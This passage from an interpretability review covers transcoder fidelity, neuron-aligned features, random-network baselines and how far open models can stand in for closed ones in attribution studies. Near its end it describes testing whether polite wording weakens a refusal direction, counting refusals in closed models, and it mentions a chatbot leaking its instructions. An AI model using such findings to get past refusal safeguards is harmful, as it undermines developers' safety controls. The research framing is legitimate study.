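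The verb features also fired outside the licence, on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs but on none of 20 control prompts. Steering against them made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. This is good evidence that the verb direction affects what Gemma writes, but weaker evidence about the whole circuit. The researchers accept that the model might be using a lookup table and that the extra structure might be an artefact of the ordinary transcoders.

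They suggest penalising each feature separately for every layer it writes to, so that shortcuts no longer get a lower penalty. One reader had already tried something similar on Qwen 3 and saw little change in how activity was spread across the layers. Either the lower penalty is not the main cause of shortcuts, or an uneven spread is a poor sign of them.

### High agreement on narrow prompts

Fidelity scores for replacement models vary widely with the prompts. In *Circuit Tracing*, top-1 agreement was 50%. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report 97.3% to 98.7% for replacements of four Qwen-3 models, with an average KL divergence below 0.003. They used 50 prompts for each of three tasks, so each replacement disagreed with its model on two to four of the 150 prompts.

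Mao and colleagues' prompts all stop partway through a fixed answer format. In one task, the model chooses only between "add", "update", "delete" and "none". Ameisen and colleagues, by contrast, removed the tokens their model could easily predict. Mao and colleagues also don't state whether this test kept the error terms they add when tracing circuits. If it did, near-perfect agreement was guaranteed.

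Researchers found no sign of a circuit for extracting facts in the smallest Qwen-3 model. They argue that a poor transcoder isn't the reason, because theirs had 98.7% agreement with the model. But agreement can't rule that out, since the transcoder for the XOR task agreed with its target completely yet lacked the features for one of the two steps.

Comparing Jacobians, as in Olah's remedy, gets closer to how a layer works. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of MLP layers and those of transcoders trained to imitate them. The similarity appeared to fall as the transcoders grew. Ameisen and colleagues had seen slight signs of the same trend when they compared the effects of changing features, even though larger transcoders had lower reconstruction error.

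One would expect this pattern if extra features store special cases. In arithmetic, transcoders used separate features for facts such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5". Other research suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically and add them with simple operations on that arrangement. Lindsey and colleagues think that describing the computation as a lookup table of arithmetic facts is accurate in some sense but misses key structure. They prefer to replace a layer with linear transformations that can each handle many cases, with only a few active at a time. Their version matched the layer's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders did, though they describe these results as preliminary.

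### Features that are single neurons

A claim about a transcoder feature is much easier to check in the target model if the feature corresponds to one neuron of the layer. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found many features whose input and output weights both closely match those of the same neuron. In the later layers of the Gemma models, these made up 6% of features at 1 billion parameters and 37% at 27 billion, but accounted for 58% and 83% of all feature activations.

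In Gemma 3 4B, these neuron features also accounted for nearly all of the match between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's. The cosine similarity between the two was about 0.3 with either the full transcoder or the neuron features alone, and about 0.05 with all the other features.

This comparison may be somewhat unfair to the other features. If Olah is right that shared neurons add irrelevant entries to the Jacobian, neurons match those entries automatically, and an ideal set of features would score lower because it leaves them out. The low score is still a reason to doubt circuits built from the other features.

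Retraining gives another reason. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights and counted how many features in one had a close match in the other.

| Features in the transcoder | With a close match in the second run | Of those, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

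Almost 98% of the features in the largest transcoder had no close match when training started from different random weights. The number of repeatable features levelled off at roughly 20,480, the number of neurons in the layer when positive and negative activity are counted separately. If a feature appears in only one run, the layer alone did not determine it, although two different sets of features could both describe the layer correctly.

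Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a surrogate from the neurons themselves. They kept only the 50 or so most active at a time and trained one linear map to correct the output. Its predictions had a lower KL divergence from the model's than the transcoders' predictions did, but its reconstruction error was much higher. Whatever reduces reconstruction error most is not necessarily what the model uses, and the same is true of directions of high variance.

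That result adds to a dispute about whether transcoders are necessary. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons on every measure they tried. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as sparse autoencoder features. Explanations based on neurons have the advantage of using parts of the target model itself, though people can still misread what a neuron responds to.

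Some of the other features do detect phrases that single neurons miss. For 76% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the phrase, compared with almost none for single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents such phrases or the transcoder has added them.

### A network with known units

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. Its neurons are mostly easy to interpret. Each MLP layer's output is a sum of eight known vectors, which a transcoder or sparse autoencoder should be able to recover, so its results can be checked against them.

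They fitted a transcoder and an autoencoder to the middle layer, each with the same number of features and the same sparsity as the layer. On average, the closest transcoder feature had a cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true vector, compared with 0.465 for the autoencoder. The transcoder still did better than the autoencoder when its sparsity rule differed from the layer's, so its advantage did not come only from sharing the layer's design.

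A transcoder can reproduce 99% of a layer's output without having found all of the layer's units. In an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, the transcoder's reconstruction error was only 1%, and it could have copied the layer exactly, but the average cosine similarity between the true vectors and their nearest matches was 0.709, which corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees. That average may combine excellent matches for common neurons with poor ones for rare neurons. The result is evidence against their conclusion that a transcoder cannot resort to convenient but unfaithful solutions because it has to reproduce what the layer does. The experiment also used a very small model that was sparse from the start, unlike ordinary language models.

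### Autoencoders on random networks

Researchers often judge features by how easy they are to describe, because there is no list of a real model's true features to check against. A language model reads the texts that activate a feature most and writes a description of it. Another run of the model then sees only that description and some texts with highlighted words, and has to identify which of those words activate the feature. A high score shows that the description predicts when the feature activates, but the target may not have learned that feature.

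*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by fitting sparse autoencoders to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies with random weights. In many settings, features from the random copies scored about as well on automated interpretability as those from the trained models, and the autoencoders reconstructed the activations about equally well. The scores differed between trained and random networks in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

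The autoencoders may have found their features in the random network rather than invented them. The probes on untrained GPT-2 showed that a random network still gives each word a recognisable pattern of activations. A feature that fires on one particular word is easy to describe, and may accurately reflect what the random network passes along. When Heap and colleagues gave a word new random numbers each time it appeared, so that it no longer had a consistent pattern, the scores fell to about chance.

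They recommend routinely using random networks as a baseline, along with measures of how abstract a feature is. One simple measure is the number of different words that activate the feature. In the trained models, features at later layers responded to a wider range of words, whereas features in the random copies responded to only one or a few words at every depth.

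## Can an open model stand in for a closed frontier model?

Probes, transcoders and circuit tracing need a model's weights, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep the weights of their frontier models secret. Outside researchers therefore study open models such as Llama and Qwen, and hope their findings also hold for the closed ones.

Most open stand-ins are used off the shelf, without being fitted to the closed model, so they can't have memorised its answers. Overfitting arises only if someone compares many open models and reports the best one's agreement with the closed model on the same prompts used to pick it. A student model trained on the closed model's answers might match it better, but it can overfit those answers, and distilled students often agree with their teachers less than expected.

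### What outsiders can see

Closed models return text and sometimes *log-probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities they gave to the most likely tokens. If a model answers "true", the text shows only that answer. The log-probabilities also show how much more likely "true" was than "false", and whether deleting a sentence from the prompt narrows that gap.

The most capable models no longer return log-probabilities. Google added them to Gemini in July 2025, and *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented them as a way to see why the model chose one word over another. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, the user J_Kvt asked Google's developer forum why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not return them, and the reply was that this was intended for all 3.X models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a Chinese-language page on using Claude through OpenAI's software,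 lists the log-probability field as always empty. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to drop requests for log-probabilities unless they have turned the model's reasoning off, which they can do with GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra but not with the stronger GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

Without log-probabilities, an outsider can send the same prompt many times and count the answers. That works if the model is unsure. But if the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities is 10, the model gives the less likely answer about once in 22,000 replies. At 30, a level GPT-4.1 exceeds on some simple reading questions, it does so about once in ten trillion. Counting would reveal the effect of deleting a sentence only if the deletion brought the model close to changing its answer.

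### Four levels of agreement

Chlenski and colleagues, a group at Meta, measured how well open models stand in for closed ones. They used eleven models from four families (Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini) and 3,270 prompts from BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages. For each prompt $x$, they computed the *log-odds* of the two answers:

$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{true} \mid x) - \log P(\text{false} \mid x)$$

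Probabilities of 88% and 12% give log-odds of about 2. *Prediction fidelity* is the squared correlation between the log-odds of a stand-in $S$ and a target $T$ across all prompts:

$$F_{\text{pred}} = r^2(\ell_S, \ell_T)$$

Unlike the $R^2$ used for Eshbaugh's surrogates, this score is unaffected by differences of scale. A stand-in gets a score of 1 even if its log-odds are always half the target's.

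For *attribution fidelity*, they deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time, including the question and the sentences of the instructions, for 27,516 deletions in all. The attribution of sentence $i$ is the resulting change:

$$\Delta\ell_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x \text{ without } i), \qquad F_{\text{attr}} = r^2(\Delta\ell_S, \Delta\ell_T)$$

If a deletion lowers the log-odds from 4 to 1, the sentence has an attribution of 3.

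*Mechanistic fidelity* compares what happens inside the two models, so it requires both sets of weights. A model's log-odds equal the dot product $z \cdot v$, where $z$ is its last layer of activations and $v$ is the difference between the output weights for "true" and "false". If a deletion changes $z$ by $\Delta z$, the attribution is

$$\Delta\ell = \lVert \Delta z \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert \cos(\Delta z, v)$$

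One mechanistic score compares the size of these changes, $\lVert \Delta z \rVert$, in the two models, and another compares their alignment with $v$, $\cos(\Delta z, v)$. A third compares how much each model attends to each sentence.

*Cross-level fidelity* is the closest to what users of a stand-in want, since it tests whether a signal $\alpha$ inside the open model predicts attributions in the closed one:

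$$F_{\text{cross}} = r^2(\alpha_S, \Delta\ell_T)$$

Chlenski and colleagues ran five of the models themselves and treated the other six as closed because they used those only through an online service. Three of those six are large Llama models with public weights, so half of the open-to-closed pairs don't include a truly closed model.

| Median squared correlation on BoolQ | Two open models | Open stand-in, closed target |
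|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.650 | 0.669 |
| Attributions | 0.399 | 0.404 |
| Attention, averaged over the network | 0.904 | needs both sets of weights |
| Size of the internal change | 0.843 | needs both sets of weights |
| Alignment of the internal change | 0.201 | needs both sets of weights |
| Stand-in's attention against target's attributions | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The open models attend to much the same sentences, yet a stand-in's attention predicts almost nothing about the closed model's attributions. This is partly because attention can't be negative, whereas a sentence can push the answer either way. Average attention is better at predicting the size of another model's attributions regardless of direction. It explains about 20% of the variation in size, or about 14% when only the sentences of the passage are included.

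One internal signal, the size of the change in a stand-in's last layer when text is deleted, does better. For passage sentences, it explains 43% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions. Over all deletions it explains only 11%, because deleting part of the instructions changes the activations a lot and the answer very little. Most internal signals still predicted a target's attributions less well than the stand-in's own attributions did, which can be computed without access to weights.

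### Agreement on the answer and agreement on the reasons

Chlenski and colleagues found a confound in the comparison that seems to show models agree much more on answers (0.669) than on reasons (0.404). The log-odds form two clusters, one for questions whose correct answer is "true" and one for the rest, and any two competent models share those clusters.

Suppose two models both give log-odds of 10 when the answer is "true" and −10 when it is "false", with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 5. If the two answers are equally common, the squared correlation between the models' log-odds is 0.64 over all questions but zero within either group. Real models do correlate within each group, but for Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o, $r^2$ falls from 0.66 over all questions to 0.42 where the answer is "true" and 0.35 where it is "false". Attributions largely avoid this inflated correlation because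 each one compares a prompt with a shortened version of itself.

The table gives medians over all 55 pairs of models, open and closed.

| Questions | Predictions | Attributions | Pairs with higher prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 |
| Answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 |
| Answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 |
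| "False", and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 |

The gap between 0.669 and 0.404 nearly closes within each answer and reverses when both models are right. That gap is therefore no longer good evidence that models agree better on confidence than on reasons. The reversal isn't good evidence that they agree better on reasons either, because keeping only correct answers narrows the range of the log-odds, which tends to lower their correlation.

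The attribution score is low in absolute terms. Repeated runs of GPT-4o agree so closely that a perfect open stand-in would score about 0.95 despite random variation. Some of the agreement between models also has nothing to do with the sentences' content. For instance, deleting the question pushes nearly any model away from its answer. To estimate this part, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's attributions among sentences with the same position and role, in prompts that matched on the correct answer and on each model's answer. The shuffled attributions still had an $r^2$ of 0.175, compared with 0.451 for the real ones.

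For passage sentences alone, the median for an open stand-in and a closed target is 0.365, compared with 0.017 after shuffling. The stand-in therefore accounts for a little over a third of the variation in how the closed model responds to losing a sentence. The 0.365 median is the best single measure of how far such models agree on the evidence.

Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a stand-in. Across the 55 pairs, the ranking by predictions was almost the same as the ranking by attributions (rank correlation 0.94).

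### Other tasks and single words

The attribution score depends heavily on the task and on what the researcher deletes. These are the medians for open stand-ins and closed targets:

| Task | Predictions | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, deleting sentences | 0.669 | 0.404 |
| BoolQ, deleting single words | 0.672 | 0.130 |
| WinoGrande, choosing which of two options fills a blank | 0.198 | 0.128 |
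| ANLI, judging whether a text supports a claim (three sets) | 0.410–0.475 | 0.203–0.239 |
| RACE, reading questions with four options | 0.751 | 0.314 |

ANLI and RACE have more than two answers, so their scores use the RV coefficient, an extension of $r^2$, and aren't comparable with the others. The ANLI figures are also less reliable because the online services omitted between 14% and 51% of the answer scores, depending on the model, and Chlenski and colleagues had to fill in low values.

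The fall from 0.404 to 0.130 for single words isn't due to noise, since the score falls about as far between open models, which give identical results on every run. A stand-in therefore gives much better evidence about which sentences a closed model relied on than about which words, but many explanations of language models highlight individual words.

The effects of changing the instructions transferred worst of all. Chlenski and colleagues replaced the standing instructions for 400 ANLI prompts with ten alternatives and recorded how each model's log-odds shifted. The average $r^2$ between the models' predictions rose from 0.385 to 0.480, but the average $r^2$ between their shifts was 0.092. To learn how a new system prompt will affect a closed model, it is better to test that model than an open one.

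### Prompts on which a stand-in works

An average of 0.4 can combine prompts on which a stand-in is excellent with prompts on which it is useless. Chlenski and colleagues looked for a way to tell these prompts apart using only the stand-in. They defined the stand-in's *support* on a prompt as the largest contribution that any single sentence in the passage makes to the stand-in's answer.

When Qwen2.5-14B stood in for GPT-4o, the two models had the same most influential sentence on 82% of prompts in the top third by support and on 47% of the rest. On the high-support prompts, choosing a sentence at random would match GPT-4o 29% of the time, and choosing the one that shares the most words with the question would match it 63% of the time. Across all six closed targets, agreement was 76% to 86% on high-support prompts and 43% to 53% on the others. The stand-in's confidence was no substitute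 for support, since agreement was never higher on the prompts where it was most confident than on the rest.

High-support prompts are mostly easy ones where a single sentence states the answer. The stand-in answered "true" on over 80% of them. A "false" answer often depends on something the passage leaves out, and deleting sentences can't reveal that.

An open model also fails as a stand-in when it doesn't share the closed model's mistake, and these are likely the cases an investigator cares about most. When a closed model answered wrongly and Qwen made the same mistake, they had the same top sentence on 66% to 80% of high-support prompts. When Qwen answered correctly instead, the figure was 40% to 49%, no better than on low-support prompts. If a closed model does something harmful that the open one doesn't do, the open one's attributions explain a different response.

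### A 90% score for cheap stand-ins

In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) report a much more optimistic figure. Explanations from Qwen2.5-7B and 14B reached over 90% of the fidelity of GPT-4o's own explanations. They use small open models to explain expensive ones because a single LIME explanation takes about 1,000 queries, and explaining 50 prompts with GPT-4o can cost over $100. They first test a stand-in on up to 50 prompts from the task, and it passes if its explanations are at least 90% as good as the target's own. They then use it only for prompts where both models give the same answer.

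This is consistent with the median of 0.404, because the two studies measure different things. Liu and colleagues count how often LIME's linear model predicts GPT-4o's answer on altered copies of the prompt. Suppose that deleting random words leaves GPT-4o's answer unchanged in 85% of copies, and that LIME fitted to GPT-4o is right on 92%. A stand-in that always predicts the original answer would then score 85/92, or 92% of the target's own fidelity, and pass the test without identifying any important words.

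Liu and colleagues' practical tests are more convincing because they measure GPT-4o's own performance. In one, they removed the least important worked examples from a prompt for as long as GPT-4o kept 90% of its performance. On average across eight tasks, they could remove 60% of the examples using GPT-4o's own explanations, 55% using a Qwen model's, and 46% at random. They report that the Qwen model's explanations achieved 91.7% of the result from GPT-4o's, but random removal achieves 76% by the same measure. The Qwen model's explanations therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between random removal and GPT-4o's own explanations.

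In another test, they added misleading examples to the prompt until GPT-4o's accuracy at judging sentiment fell below 80%. Removing the examples that the stand-in's explanations marked as harmful restored accuracy to 94.0%, compared with 94.2% using GPT-4o's own explanations and 87.1% with random removal. The open model's finding held up in the closed one, which confirms that the same examples harm both models but doesn't show how they do so.

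### Does fitting the stand-in help?

Liu and colleagues suggest that light fine-tuning could bring a stand-in closer to its target, but leave this to future work. The nearest evidence comes from distillation. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) studies *interactions*, the joint effects of several parts of an input on the output. Distilled students shared more of their teacher's strongest interactions than undistilled students did, so fitting one model to another can make the reasons behind their outputs more similar.

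Results for image models depend on how the student is trained and designed. In *Transferring Visual Explanations* (2026), a student trained with a weight of 0.9 on the teacher's probabilities lost accuracy and did worse on all four attribution measures. With a weight of 0.1, the student located the relevant part of the image about as well as an undistilled student, or slightly better. Convolutional students, which use an older type of image network, got worse at fine detail after distillation, while a transformer student improved on every measure. An outsider who doesn't know a closed model's design can't tell in advance which result to expect.

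Fitting the student to complete prompts also doesn't determine how it will respond when text is deleted. If two sentences in every fitting passage each state the answer, the target and the student may rely on different ones, just as Lakkaraju and Bastani's model and surrogate may rely on different features when two are identical. Adding shortened prompts to the fitting data would correct the student, but it could then memorise the effects of those particular deletions. To detect this, one should compare the student's attributions with the target's on new passages, using the same open model before fitting as the control.

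Even this fitting is harder for models that return only text. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) train a network to tell the target's real prompt–reply pairs from false ones. Some false pairs contain replies by people or other models, and others combine fragments of different prompts and replies. A second network then learns to pick the prompt sentences that best fit a chosen sentence of the reply. After training, it explains new replies without querying the target.

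Rezaee and colleagues include the mismatched fragments to stop the surrogate from relying on shortcuts such as a shared topic. But if the fragments come from prompts on unrelated subjects, the surrogate may still be able to spot them by topic alone. The method is also observational, as they acknowledge. A prompt sentence about Paris may fit a reply about Paris even if the target would have given the same reply without it. An optional step addresses this by sending shortened prompts to the target and training on the new replies.

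### What each kind of evidence supports

None of the closed models in Chlenski and colleagues' study is still at the frontier. They left out Claude and GPT-5, saying that neither family exposes log-probabilities, although developers' tests in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got some log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 with reasoning turned off. The study covers only questions with a fixed set of answers, and each model had to answer immediately. GPT-6 Astra always reasons first, so deleting a sentence can change its reasoning as well as its answer, and the BoolQ figures may not apply to it.

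A closed model can also change while people are studying it, so its fidelity scores should include the date of measurement. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical results in five repeated runs, but those attributions had a correlation of 0.925 with the ones from two months earlier.

| Evidence | Access needed | Claim about the closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Both models give the same answers on a stated set of prompts | The target's text | It will usually give the stand-in's answer on similar prompts |
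| The same deletions have similar effects on both | The target's log-probabilities, or its text if answers flip | It relies on the same passages in prompts of that kind |
| A signal inside the stand-in predicts the target's attributions | As above, plus the stand-in's weights | The signal helps find passages that influence it |
| The same internal change has the same effect in both | Both models' weights | It may use a similar mechanism |

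All these claims are about typical behaviour. Even when the average is high, the closed model may have a rare failure that the stand-in lacks, just as a surrogate that agrees with a chatbot 99.9% of the time could miss every case where the chatbot leaks its instructions.

An open model can still suggest what to test. Suppose researchers find that Llama refuses a request when a certain internal direction is active, and that polite wording weakens that activation. An outsider can send a closed model polite and blunt versions of the same requests and count the refusals. The explanation doesn't carry over if politeness makes no difference. If politeness lowers the refusal rate, the prediction was right, but the closed model may respond to politeness for some other reason. Only its developer can look for the direction and change it. Anthropic has made this kind of internal change in Claude 3.5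 Haiku to test circuits found with a replacement model.
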